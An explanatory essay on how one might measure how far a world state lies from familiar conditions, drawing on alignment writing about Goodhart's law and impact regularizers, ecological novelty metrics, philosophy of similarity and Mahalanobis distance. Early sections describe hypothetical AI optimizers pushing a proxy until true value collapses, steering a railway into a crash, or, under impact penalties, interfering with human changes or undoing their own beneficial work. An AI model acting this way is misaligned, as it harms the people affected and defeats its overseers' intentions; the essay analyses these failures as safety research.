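# Measuring how far a world state lies from familiar conditions

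## Why distance from familiar conditions matters and what a measure of it needs

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people want. Some writers in the field propose that a powerful AI should keep the world within familiar conditions, because nobody can say with much confidence what people would want in very different ones. Applying that rule requires a way to tell how far a possible world state (a description of how the world is at some time) lies from familiar conditions. No one has built such a measure for whole worlds, but ecologists and climate scientists have built smaller ones for forests, food webs and oceans. Their work shows fairly well which decisions a measure involves.

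A world without cancer or poverty is a good test case because it isn't obvious whether such a world is familiar. Most people get through most days without cancer, so a cancer-free world might look like the present one with fewer hospital wards, but no society on record has been free of the disease. The answer matters because many people hope AI will bring about such worlds. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, an essay on when to build AI far beyond human ability, weighs unprecedented risks from the AI itself against the chance to remove or greatly reduce the misfortunes people live with now. In a discussion of *The costs of caution*, one participant doubts that AI would advance medicine by a century, since trials and distribution take time however many researchers there are, and the reply uses a cure for cancer as its example. Whoever is right about the speed, a rule of caution that ruled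 out the cure would forgo a large benefit.

### Goodhart's law, with and without true values

People who make the proposal are usually worried about Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good stand-in for what people want once someone optimizes hard for it. For example, a university department that rewards the number of papers gets more research at first, but later gets many versions of the same paper. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, that any pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control.

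That example comes from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, which also works through a small numerical case using a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. The model represents a world state as a list of numbers, one per feature. The case has two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero. The true value of a state is x + y, and limited resources confine the world to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best reachable state has both features at about 3.32. An optimizer that can measure only happiness raises x, and once resources run out it cuts y to raise x further, until y reaches zero and x reaches about 4.25. If the world started at (3, 3), its total value falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it started at (2, 2), its total value rises slightly from 4, so maximizing a proxy doesn't always do harm. Neth's condition for harm is that the world now has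 some of a feature the proxy ignores, and that every reachable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present.

Even a stand-in that leaves nothing out can fail. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI that controls two railway switches, which makes four possible states. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. If the AI assigns the same values to the first three but 1.0 to the crash, strong optimization leads to the crash, even though the AI is wrong about only one state. They prove that in a finite world where people rate no state as perfect, any training guarantee loose enough to allow one wrong state also allows a catastrophic value function. This worst-case result shows that such a function could satisfy the guarantee, but doesn't establish how often training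 would produce one.

Both of these models score the AI against a true value function that people are supposed to have. Charlie Steiner, in *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts from 2021, denies that there is one. People are physical systems, and to infer values from a physical system an observer has to choose which atoms belong to the person, what to do when the person says different things on different days, and how to extend the result to new circumstances. Reasonable observers can choose differently and end up with different value models, meaning models that predict how people would judge a state. These models mostly agree in everyday conditions but disagree in strange ones, which Stuart Armstrong, another alignment writer, calls model splintering. Steiner compares a value model to Newtonian mechanics, which works at ordinary speeds but should carry a warning label for speeds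 near that of light.

So Steiner restates Goodhart's law in terms of one value model diverging from other reasonable ones, instead of a proxy diverging from the true values. In this version, an AI should be cautious about pushing the world into states where that happens. In Steiner's example, ten models of someone's taste in food rate a meal. Nine give it 2 out of 10, and the tenth gives it 1,000 out of 10. The plain average is 101.8, so an AI that went by averages would serve the meal. Steiner would rather give the pessimistic models extra weight, or lower a plan's score when the models' ratings of it diverge.

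Steiner concedes that this makes no sense if one of the ten models is the true one and we don't know which. In that case the AI should assign probabilities to the models and average them. This seems to be a serious weakness, since many people believe in true values, but the case for caution doesn't rest entirely on Steiner's view of what values are. As noted in the comments on an earlier post in the sequence, models fitted to the same data tend to agree near the data and can diverge far from it, so the highest estimate far from the data is likely to be too high. An AI that corrects for this will stay fairly close to past experience anyway, though if there are true values, enough evidence could eventually make a strange state safe to choose.

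Readers also challenged Steiner's main claim. One argued that the posts show only that a good description of someone's values is hard to find, not that none exists. Steiner answered that the target was mostly the naive idea of scoring an AI's results against a person's actual utility function. Another reader saw no problem with values that vary with surroundings, such as wanting apples in ancestral conditions, Doritos now, and simulated wafers in some transhuman future. On this view, people need only coherent preferences within each environment and about which environment to be in. If that were right, distance from familiar conditions would matter much less, because an AI could look up the values that go with the new conditions. Steiner replied that people aren't coherent even within one environment, and that dividing environments more finely only recreates the problem at a smaller scale.

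Existing research doesn't settle this, but it suggests that nobody understands the target well. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values, and that they rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. This is evidence about researchers' habits, and values might still be definite even if researchers have been careless about defining them.

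### When every option is unfamiliar

In a comment on the last post, "Goodhart: Endgame", a reader summed up the argument and added that we already trust our own future preferences in strange situations because we have no alternative. Steiner disagreed only with that addition. Steiner would not trust their own evaluations in strange states, least of all in states "chosen specifically so that Charlie's evaluations are really weird", and would want a trustworthy AI to examine such states and then avoid them. The reader agreed that deliberately chosen cases are very problematic, but had more ordinary ones in mind. Because the future differs from the past, especially if we want AI to invent new technologies, the reader argued that "sometimes every option is out-of-distribution", or outside past experience.

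The objection seems right, and it defeats any rule of the form "never leave the record", because even a world with one new cancer drug has something no earlier world had. The objection is weaker against Steiner's position on chosen states. A search through an enormous number of possible worlds for the one that a value model rates highest will tend to turn up that model's mistakes. People wanted a cure for cancer long before AI, so that wish didn't come from such a search, but the particular society that an AI designs around the cure might come from one.

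The objection does show that a yes-or-no verdict isn't enough. If every option is unfamiliar, an AI needs to know which are more so. Ecologists had the same problem with "novel ecosystems", places that human activity has turned into something without precedent. *Quantifying Novelty*, a page on that research, argues that a two-way label makes places nearly impossible to compare, and favours a continuous scale. But even a good scale would miss part of Steiner's concern, because two states can lie equally far from the record even if people drifted into one and an optimizer picked the other for its abnormally high score.

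Some ways of being cautious don't require measuring distance. A quantilizer, which Cross and colleagues recommend considering, picks at random from the top few per cent of actions instead of taking the best one. If the pool consists of everyday actions, it stays near familiar conditions by construction. Steiner objects that a quantilizer is a weak optimizer, because a random draw from the top 1 per cent falls well short of what is needed to solve problems that people find hard (presumably including curing cancer).

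### Unfamiliar, bad, and changed by the AI

Distance from familiar conditions describes how a state compares with a set of records, not whether anyone should want it. A famine is bad but familiar, while an end to poverty would be good but, by some measures, unlike anything on record. Heger, Bernard-Verdier and colleagues (2019), in *Towards an Integrative, Eco-Evolutionary Understanding of Ecological Novelty*, ask ecologists to use "novelty" in this descriptive way and to decide separately what to do. Steiner likewise accepts that terrible things can happen within familiar conditions, so an AI would need some other method to avoid those. Distance could give a hint about how far to trust people's judgement of a state, or a machine's model of that judgement.

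Distance from familiar conditions also differs from the amount of change an AI causes. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) review attempts to build AI that achieves its task while doing as little else as possible. They define an action as low impact if it makes little difference compared with what would otherwise have happened. Measuring impact therefore means comparing the world with a hypothetical one, while measuring familiarity means comparing it with recorded ones, and the two can give opposite results. An AI that prevents a nuclear war has an enormous impact but keeps the world as people know it. If doctors eliminate cancer while an AI does nothing, the world is in a new condition even though the AI had no impact.

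Choosing the hypothetical world to compare against has proved difficult. The simplest option is the state of things when the AI started. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) reports experiments in which this choice made agents interfere with changes that had nothing to do with them. An AI of this kind would have a reason to stop the doctors. Another option is the world as it would be if the AI had never acted, but this can give an agent a reason to undo its own work. In one test, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. It then has a reason to put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the world used for comparison. By the same logic, an AI that had cured cancer would have a reason to bring the deaths back. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) explains a repair, which is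 to compare each action with doing nothing from the previous moment on. This removes the incentive to undo, but doing nothing is not always safe. Naiff and Goel note that a self-driving car halfway round a bend would crash if it did nothing.

The first of these faults also affects measures of familiarity. Comparing the world with its starting state measures familiarity against a record with only one entry, the day someone switched the AI on. A longer record leaves more room for change, but an AI told to keep the world familiar could still have reason to block a human invention. Steiner sometimes writes of keeping the world within the region where our preferences hold, and sometimes of being conservative about pushing it out of that region. The second wording is safer because it limits what the AI does without requiring it to restrain anyone else.

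### The parts of a measure

Heger and colleagues cite an earlier definition by Radeloff and colleagues, under which a system is novel to the extent that it differs from some baseline in at least one respect. *A conceptual framework for measuring ecological novelty*, published in 2025, describes much the same steps, comparing a target with a reference set and summarizing the differences. It warns that the choices made in these steps, above all the choice of reference set, can change the result. For world states, it helps to list five parts of the measure.

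- Features are the properties of a world state that the measure takes into account, such as the cancer death rate or the share of people below a poverty line.
- The reference set is the collection of recorded conditions that count as familiar, which for poverty might be every country in every year since 1950, or only the rich countries of the last decade.
- The distance rule is the formula that turns differences in features into one number, for instance the gap between a cancer death rate of zero and the lowest rate on record.
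- The unit of comparison is whatever one holds up against the record: a world without poverty has no precedent, while a single life without poverty has a great many.
- The threshold is the distance beyond which a state counts as unfamiliar, say a cancer death rate more than a fixed amount below any that a country has reached.

Measures of an AI's impact have most of the parts that a measure of familiarity needs. Naiff and Goel describe one that would use billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates every feature with and without its action, and its impact is the expected size of the largest difference. The same method would measure familiarity if a record of familiar conditions replaced the estimates for the world without the action.

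In ecology the usual distance is the one to the nearest member of the reference set. In symbols, a state s with reference set R has novelty

min D(s, r), taken over every r in R,

where D is the distance rule. *Novelty, variability, and resilience*, a study of a marine food web, applies this to projections for 2019 to 2090, with the years 2000 to 2018 as its reference set, and tries three versions of D. One compares the quantity of each species, another the proportions of the species in the whole, and the last adds up the differences species by species. The choice would matter for poverty too. If every income in the world doubled, a rule that compares amounts would register a large move, and a rule that compares proportions would register none.

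In an invented example, the only feature is the share of deaths due to cancer, the unit is one country in one year, and the share normally varies by about one percentage point from year to year. If the lowest share on record is 6 per cent, a country with no cancer deaths lies 6 of these variations from its nearest precedent. If someone then finds good records for another country where the share was 1.5 per cent, the distance drops to 1.5, though nothing about the first country has changed.

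Whether 6 is a lot depends on the threshold. *Novel and disappearing climates in the global surface ocean* treats 2 to 4 standard deviations of a place's year-to-year climate variation as moderate novelty and anything above 4 as extreme. By those cut-offs, adding one record to the reference set moves the cancer-free country from extreme to unremarkable. The reference set also grows on its own as time passes. Heger and colleagues point out that novelty wears off for a living thing, since the longer it lives with a condition, the more chance it has to adapt. A population that spends decades watching cancer deaths fall adds to its own record during that time.

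The ocean cut-offs mark conditions that are rare relative to past variation, which is useful for studying a climate. But there is no particular reason why value models should start to contradict each other at 4 standard deviations or any other round number. A threshold for Steiner's purpose would have to come from evidence about where people's judgements, or the models of them, begin to conflict.

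## Why the choice of features decides which states are close

The features have to come before the other four parts of a measure, because they determine which differences the distance rule can combine. Describing two worlds completely doesn't remove the need to choose features. A theorem from pattern recognition shows that if every possible description counts equally, any two different worlds are exactly as alike as any other two.

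### The ugly duckling theorem

Suppose world states differ only in whether people have cured cancer and whether they have ended poverty. There are then four possible states: neither, cancer cured only, poverty ended only, and both. A predicate is anything that is true or false of a state, such as "poverty remains". Predicates that are true of exactly the same states count as one, so that no similarity is counted twice. Each predicate is defined by which of the four states it is true of, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates.

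Two states share a predicate if it is true of both. The predicate can be true or false of each of the other two states, so any two states share 2 × 2 = 4 predicates.

| Shared by "neither" and "cancer cured only" | Shared by "neither" and "both" |
|---|---|
| Poverty remains | People have solved both problems or neither |
| At least one problem remains | Cancer has not been cured without an end to poverty |
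| Poverty has not ended without a cure for cancer | Poverty has not ended without a cure for cancer |
| The predicate that is true of every state | The predicate that is true of every state |

Most people would say the present world, which has done neither, is more like a world that has only cured cancer than like one that has done both. The count doesn't support this. Each pair also has four predicates true only of its first state, four true only of its second and four true of neither, so any formula that uses only these numbers gives the same result for each pair. Adding features doesn't help. According to 37steps, a site about pattern recognition, k yes-or-no features allow 2ᵏ states and 2 raised to the power 2ᵏ predicates. With ten features, there are 1,024 states and the number of predicates has 309 digits, but any two different states still share exactly a quarter of them.

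Satosi Watanabe published the theorem in 1969 and named it after Hans Christian Andersen's ugly duckling. It seems to imply that the duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Nobody believes that, so some part of the argument must be wrong. Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, separates the theorem from two further premises: that every predicate picks out a property, and that resemblance depends only on how many properties two things share.

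The obvious fix of removing properties from the list can fail. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted properties joined by "and" but rejected those formed with "not" or "or". Blumson argues that this restriction leaves each thing with at most one property, so no two different things resemble each other at all. Blumson prefers to keep the full list and weight the shared properties by how natural or important they are.

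Weighting the predicates breaks the tie. If "cancer is cured", "poverty has ended" and their opposites each get a weight of 1 and everything else gets 0, the present world shares one weighted predicate with a world that has only cured cancer and none with a world that has also ended poverty. The world that has only cured cancer is therefore closer, as most people would expect, but this ordering comes from the weights, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer these weights to others.

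### The same weather in two vocabularies

An example from David Miller, a philosopher of science, makes it hard to defend preferring the feature "cancer is cured" to "people have solved both problems or neither" on the grounds that the first is simple and the second complicated. The example comes from a debate about truthlikeness, or how close a false theory is to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) describes the debate at length.

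Karl Popper started the debate in the 1960s. He thought that scientific theories are nearly always false but that science makes progress anyway, which requires some false theories to be closer to the truth than others. His first definition compared theories by their true and false consequences. In 1974 Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that, under this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. Tichý proposed instead counting how many basic traits a description gets right, which is also the simplest distance rule for world states.

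Miller's objection to the new proposal uses three traits of the weather. Suppose the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. The true weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, and three false descriptions score as follows.

| Description in the old words | Errors | The same weather in the new words | Errors |
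|---|---|---|---|
| Not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | Not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | Not hot, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | Not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The order reverses, although each row describes the same weather twice. We can't dismiss the new words as logically more complicated, because someone who grew up with them could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan" and "windy" as "hot if and only if Arizonan". Each vocabulary therefore looks artificial to people who grew up with the other.

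The trick works on the four worlds as well. Suppose we describe each world by whether it has cured cancer and whether it is "in step", meaning that people have solved both problems or neither. The present world hasn't cured cancer and is in step. A world that has only cured cancer differs from it on both features, while a world that has also ended poverty differs on only one, so the world with both problems solved is now closer to the present.

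"In step" is a strange feature to care about, but some pairs of vocabularies are ordinary on both sides. Suppose that in some country a typical poor household earns $10,000 a year and a typical rich one $50,000. One possible future raises the poor household's income by $10,000 and leaves the rich one's alone, and another raises both by $10,000. If the features are the two incomes, the changes add up to $10,000 in the first future and $20,000 in the second. If the features are the poor household's income and the gap between the two, the totals swap, because the first future also narrows the gap by $10,000 and the second leaves it as it was. Economists use incomes and gaps all the time. (Some distance rules that allow for how features vary together give the same answer either way, because a gap is a simple subtraction, but they aren't immune to every change of vocabulary.)

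One reply to Miller is that the two vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities. In the old vocabulary, "not hot, rainy, windy" is one change away from the truth, but its supposed translation into the new vocabulary is three changes away. If a possibility's identity depends partly on which others are next to it, the translation must have failed, and there is no contradiction. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, likewise rejects Miller's demand that closeness to the truth survive translation.

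This may rescue the logic, but it doesn't help much in comparing worlds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two groups of weather researchers could have the same evidence and make matching guesses, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it. Two AI systems with different vocabularies could similarly disagree about whether a cure for cancer takes the world far from familiar conditions, without either being mistaken. Anyone relying on them would still need to know which vocabulary to use.

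### Rarity depends on the scale

Another way to avoid choosing features would be to call a state unfamiliar if it is improbable given what has happened before. But some features, such as income, vary continuously, and hardly any country has an average income of exactly $15,204.17. For these features, statisticians use probability density, which is the share of cases per unit of the scale and therefore depends on which scale is used.

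In an invented record with one entry per country per year, 10 per cent of the entries have an average income between $1,000 and $2,000, and 50 per cent have one between $10,000 and $20,000. The lower band is $1,000 wide, so it holds 0.01 per cent of the entries per dollar. The upper band is $10,000 wide, so it holds 0.005 per cent per dollar. When income is measured in dollars, the richer countries therefore have half the density of the poorer ones and look rarer.

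Many economists would use the logarithm of income instead, because equal steps on that scale represent equal ratios. Each band is then one doubling wide, and the densities are 10 and 50 per cent per doubling. The poorer countries now look five times as rare as the richer ones, although the data are the same.

The general rule is that re-expressing x as f(x) changes the density to

density of f(x) = density of x ÷ |f′(x)|,

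where f′(x) is the rate at which the new scale moves as the old one does. Stretching part of the scale lowers the density there, and squeezing it raises the density. For the natural logarithm f′(x) is 1/x, so the density of log income is the density of income multiplied by income itself. The upper band's incomes are ten times the lower band's, which is enough to turn half the density into five times the density.

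Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, use this rule to explain a puzzle in machine learning. Engineers had hoped to detect unusual inputs by training a model to estimate the density of normal ones, but models trained on one collection of images often failed to flag images from a quite different collection. Several researchers blamed imperfect estimates. Le Lan and Dinh show that a perfect estimate wouldn't guarantee success either, and that the scope for manipulation is very wide:

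- Re-expressing each value as its rank in the record, from 0 to 1, makes the density the same everywhere, so that nothing is rarer than anything else. (With several features the procedure is more involved, but the result is the same.)
- Under mild conditions, for almost any scoring of states someone cares to write down, there is a reversible re-expression in which the densities equal those scores.
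- With two or more features, a re-expression can exchange the densities of a common state and a rare one while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. Insisting that the re-expressed data follow a bell curve therefore doesn't help.

Most of these re-expressions are contrived, and the proofs assume that no state has a density of exactly zero, so they may not cover a world without cancer, which lies outside anything on record. The choice of scale still affects how far away that world is. Stretching or squeezing a single scale changes the distances between values but not their order, so a cancer death rate of zero stays below every recorded rate. Suppose the lowest rate on record is 100 deaths per 100,000 people and another country has a rate of 200. On a plain scale, zero is as far from 100 as 100 is from 200. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 200 to 100 is one halving, but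 no number of halvings reaches zero, so a complete cure is infinitely far from every country that has ever existed. Both scales are reasonable, and the choice between them could decide whether a cautious AI may eliminate cancer entirely.

Le Lan and Dinh consider ways to avoid this dependence on scale. The share of entries in a band is the same on every scale, so one could use shares instead of densities. But someone has to choose the bands, and bands of equal width in dollars differ from bands of equal ratio. Alternatively, one can divide the density of normal cases by the density that unusual cases would have. This ratio doesn't change when the data are re-expressed, but it requires a guess about what unusual cases are like. That guess can be reasonable for images, but for whole worlds it would mean saying how unfamiliar worlds are distributed before measuring which ones are unfamiliar.

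### Similar in what respect?

In "Seven Strictures on Similarity", an essay from the early 1970s that appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the philosopher Nelson Goodman holds that calling two things similar is uninformative unless we say in what respect. Any two things share some property, but no two share every property. Counting the shared properties leads to Watanabe's result, which Goodman also derives. Similarity is relative in the same way as motion. A passenger on a train is moving relative to the track but not relative to the seat, so asking whether the passenger is "really" moving is an incomplete question.

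Goodman is completely certain that the future will resemble the past, but has no idea in what way. This matters if an AI must follow a rule to keep the world as it has been, because every possible future satisfies that rule in some respect. In Goodman's best-known example, a stone is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald that people have examined so far is both green and grue. After the date, an AI could keep newly found emeralds as they have always been by keeping them green or by keeping them grue, but to be grue they would have to be blue. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proves a general theorem that covers both grue emeralds and the ugly duckling.

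Even after we name the respects in which things are compared, we still have to decide how much each one counts. At an airport, a bystander may group suitcases by colour and shape, while the pilot cares mostly about weight and the owner about destination. Goodman also describes three glasses, the first holding water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with red vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but to someone who is thirsty, the first and third are more similar. Even a single feature may have more than one reasonable ordering. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D just above it than to the C an octave higher, but a musician might well say that the two Cs are more alike.

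Goodman also argues that once someone has named the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" is no longer needed, because "similar in being red" just means that both things are red. This seems a weak objection to measuring familiarity, since a measure that lists its features and weights could drop the word without losing anything. The serious difficulty is Goodman's claim that importance varies too much with context and interests to support any fixed distinction.

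### Natural properties

David Lewis, who agreed with much of Goodman's diagnosis, thought that the world itself determines some of the weights. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, treats any class of things, however miscellaneous, as a property. Such properties "carve reality at the joints — and everywhere else as well", so sharing one need not make things similar. But a small minority are natural, and things resemble each other by sharing those. Naturalness comes in degrees. Being metallic, for example, may be only somewhat natural, because there may be no single basic property that all metallic things share, only a closely related family of properties of which each has one or another. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, note that Lewis would rank having a negative charge as far more natural than either having a negative charge or belonging to a spoon.

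Counting only natural properties would deal with "grue", "Minnesotan" and "in step", but it is hard to know which properties are natural. In Miller's example, someone who learns only that it is rainy can conclude, in the old vocabulary, that "not hot, rainy, windy" is closer to the truth than "not hot, not rainy, windy", whatever the heat and wind turn out to be. In the new vocabulary that no longer follows, so someone who doesn't know which vocabulary is natural can't tell whether the conclusion holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that evidence might help identify the natural properties, for instance evidence about which features enter into causal relations. One could then assign a probability to each candidate set of natural properties and average the distances.

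For world states, however, finding the perfectly natural properties would not be enough, and might even make things worse. These properties would presumably belong to fundamental physics, like charge and mass. Filling a large reservoir moves billions of tonnes of matter, while ending poverty might consist largely of changes in bank records, diets and roofs. If distance were measured by where the mass is, filling the reservoir could easily be the greater departure from the present. A useful measure has to work with features such as incomes and death rates, which are natural only to some degree, and naturalness gives little guidance in choosing among them. It is grounds for excluding a contrived property such as "being either negatively charged or part of a spoon", but not for choosing between dollars and their logarithms, or between incomes and the gaps between them.

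Philosophers also disagree about whether there are natural properties at all. On one sceptical view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, people who rank properties by naturalness are projecting their own concerns onto the world. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* tries to rebuild Lewis's other theories without perfectly natural properties. Someone can measure familiarity without settling this disagreement, because if the sceptics are right, rankings of naturalness reflect the human concerns that the measure is meant to protect.

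Closeness between whole worlds also depends on which features count, as Lewis's work shows. To explain sentences like "if it had rained, the match would have stopped", Lewis looked at the possible worlds closest to ours in which it rained and asked whether the match stopped there. Lewis accepted that this closeness is somewhat indeterminate, and thought that the sentences are indeterminate in the same way. Kit Fine objected with the sentence "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust". It sounds true, but a world where the button fails and life goes on is surely more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied in 1979 with weights that make the ruined world closer. They give great weight to a perfect match of past events and to avoiding extra breaches of natural law, and little or no weight to rough similarity in what happens afterwards. These weights may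 well suit Lewis's purpose of saying what would have followed from an event. They would be terrible for keeping the world familiar, because they count a world ruined by nuclear war as close to ours.

### Letting a purpose set the weights

If weights that suit one job are wrong for another, it makes sense to choose them for each job. The psychologist Amos Tversky published a precise way to do this in 1977. In his model, the similarity of two things is the weighted importance of the features they share minus the weighted importance of the features that only one of them has, and the context determines the weights. A quantity can vary with context and still have an exact value in each one, which undercuts Goodman's suspicion that anything so changeable can't be defined.

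The purpose of a comparison also settles some of the choices that naturalness left open. The pilot is right to compare suitcases by weight because the aircraft's behaviour depends on it, which can be checked. Steiner's version of caution depends on where reasonable models of people's values stop agreeing. If people's judgement of a country's condition responds more to percentage changes in income than to dollar changes, that is a reason to use logarithms. If they react to inequality as well as to hardship, the income gap should be one of the features. Features like "Minnesotan" can be left out unless somebody's judgement turns out to depend on them.

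The purpose has to be fairly specific, though. "Stay near familiar conditions" isn't specific enough, because two people can judge the distance between the same two worlds differently without either being mistaken. A pension fund manager would consider a cure for cancer a large departure, because members would live longer and draw more money, while a mapmaker would consider it no departure at all.

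A harder problem is that anyone who looks for the important features by studying how past societies differed could miss the features those societies shared. Tversky noticed that people tend to give little weight to a feature shared by everything they are comparing, until they add something that lacks it. For instance, people comparing only European countries pay little attention to their being European until a country from another continent joins the list. All past societies had cancer, so its presence would never show up as a difference between them, and the record contains no judgements by people who lived without it.

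## Judging variables one at a time or in combination

A measure can treat each chosen feature separately or take account of which values occur together. Suppose that every country on record without poverty has been rich, and that an AI proposes a future in which a country has no poverty and an average income of $10,000 a year. Some countries have had no poverty and plenty have had that income, but none has had both. This is combination novelty, in which every feature is within its recorded range but the values have not occurred together. In single-variable novelty, at least one feature is outside its recorded range.

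### Checking each feature separately

The simplest test is a box. For each feature, one notes the lowest and highest values in the reference set. A state x passes if

lowest recorded value of feature j ≤ xⱼ ≤ highest recorded value of feature j, for every j.

The permitted region is a rectangle with two features and a box with three. The test is easy to explain and compute, but it depends only on the most extreme records. A single tiny, oil-rich country could widen the permitted range of income for every other country.

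Counting standard deviations from the mean is less sensitive to a single odd record. The formula is

z = (value − mean) ÷ standard deviation,

where the standard deviation is a typical distance from the mean. If life expectancy on record averages 70 years with a standard deviation of 8, a country at 86 years has a z of 2. To get one number for several features, people often square the z values, add them up and take the square root, which gives ordinary straight-line distance.

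A third option is Gower's distance, the average difference between two states after dividing each difference by the feature's recorded range:

G = (1/K) × the sum over all K features of |xₖ − rₖ| ÷ rangeₖ.

Here x is the new state and r is one of the records. If recorded poverty rates span 60 percentage points and incomes span $36,000, two countries that differ by 15 points and $27,000 have a Gower distance of (0.25 + 0.75) ÷ 2 = 0.5, meaning that they differ by half the recorded range, averaged over the two variables. King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, use this distance to check whether historical data can answer a what-if question. They count a record as near the imagined case if it is closer than roughly the average distance between pairs of records, and report what share of the records are near. This share is a better guide to the amount of relevant experience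 than the single nearest record, since that record might be a fluke.

### Two points at the same distance

Suppose the features are average income and life expectancy, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, and their correlation is 0.9. (A correlation of 1 means that the points fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that the two features have no straight-line relation.) One country is at (1.5, 1.5), well above average on both. Another is at (1.5, −1.5), with the same income but a life expectancy well below average.

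If the records reach at least 1.5 standard deviations either side of the mean, both countries pass the box test. Their z values have the same size, and both countries lie at the same ordinary distance from the centre, √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1. Their Gower distances are also equal if the centre is used as the record r. But with a correlation of 0.9 between the variables, the second country is very unusual, while the first is not.

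Mahalanobis distance, which goes back to a 1936 paper by P. C. Mahalanobis, separates them. Etherington (2019), in *Mahalanobis distances and ecological niche modelling*, gives the formula as

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m),

where m is the list of means and S is a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. For two features in standard deviations with correlation r, it comes down to

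D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) ÷ (1 − r²).

For the first country, D² is (2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25) ÷ 0.19, or about 2.4, so D is about 1.5. For the second, D² is (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) ÷ 0.19 = 45, so D is about 6.7.

A plot of the records shows why. With a correlation of 0.9, they form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal where income and life expectancy rise together. The standard deviation is about 1.38 along the cloud but only about 0.32 across it. Both countries are 2.1 from the centre, one along the cloud and the other across it. Mahalanobis distance divides each country's distance by the standard deviation in its direction, which gives about 1.5 for the first country and more than 6 for the second.

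Etherington also explains how to turn D² into a probability if the features jointly follow a bell curve. About 31 per cent of cases would then lie farther out than the first country, and about one in six billion farther out than the second. The second figure shouldn't be taken literally, because no dataset of countries has billions of records, but the second country is clearly the unusual one.

The difference also matters for predicting what people would think of a state. Suppose one value model rates countries by income, another by life expectancy, and a third by the average of the two. All three rate the first country at 1.5, but they rate the second at 1.5, −1.5 and 0, respectively. As long as income and life expectancy rise and fall together, the record contains little evidence about which of them people care about, and there is little reason to find out. When they no longer do, how people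 would rate a country depends on which one they care about. Steiner's version of caution is meant to avoid this kind of disagreement between value models, and a box would not prevent it.

Gower's distance does somewhat better if one measures to every record instead of to the centre. No record combines high income with low life expectancy, so the second country has no close neighbour. But the formula still gives a gap of a given size the same weight in every direction, even if the features rarely differ in that way.

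### Duplicate features

Ordinary distance also has the fault of counting the same fact as many times as it appears in the list. Suppose income and life expectancy are uncorrelated this time, and someone adds a third column that gives income in euros. A country 2 standard deviations above the mean in income alone moves from a distance of 2 to √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. A country equally unusual in life expectancy alone stays at 2. Income now counts for more, even though the new column adds no information. *A Mahalanobis metric for regional climate change analysis*, a blog post, makes the same point about adding a second copy of mean annual temperature to a set of climate data.

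Mahalanobis distance corrects for this because the two income columns never differ in the record, so the second adds no new direction of variation. The formula fails for an exact copy because it would have to divide by a variation of zero. The usual fix is to drop the direction with no variation, which puts the country back at 2. Near-copies don't need this fix. If two measures of income have a correlation of 0.99 and both are at 2, the Mahalanobis distance is still almost exactly 2. This is a considerable advantage because a list of features for world states would probably contain many near-copies, such as the shares of people below several different poverty lines.

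It also gives the same distance whether a country is described by a poor and a rich household's incomes or by one income and the gap between the two, because the table S changes along with the description. If the two incomes vary by similar amounts and have a correlation above 0.5, raising both by $10,000 is a smaller departure under both descriptions than raising only the poor household's by that amount. Switching to logarithms can still change the answer.

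Some evidence suggests that the correction picks up real differences. The blog post tests how often a year's weather in part of British Columbia can be matched to the right climate zone by finding the most similar case. Matching succeeded 41 per cent of the time with each climate variable scaled by its usual year-to-year variation, and 47 per cent of the time after a second scaling turned the measure into a Mahalanobis distance. The gain is modest and comes from one task, but both measures used the same data.

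The method has weaknesses that would matter more for whole worlds than for weather. Dividing by the usual variation makes small discrepancies look huge wherever the record hardly varies. If the two near-identical measures of income stand at 2 and 1.5 instead of both at 2, the distance jumps from 2 to about 3.9, although the discrepancy might be a clerical error. Analysts therefore often discard directions that vary very little. But these include features that all past societies shared, such as having cancer. For such a feature, analysts must either divide by zero, which puts a cancer-free country infinitely far away, or discard it, which leaves the cure out of the distance.

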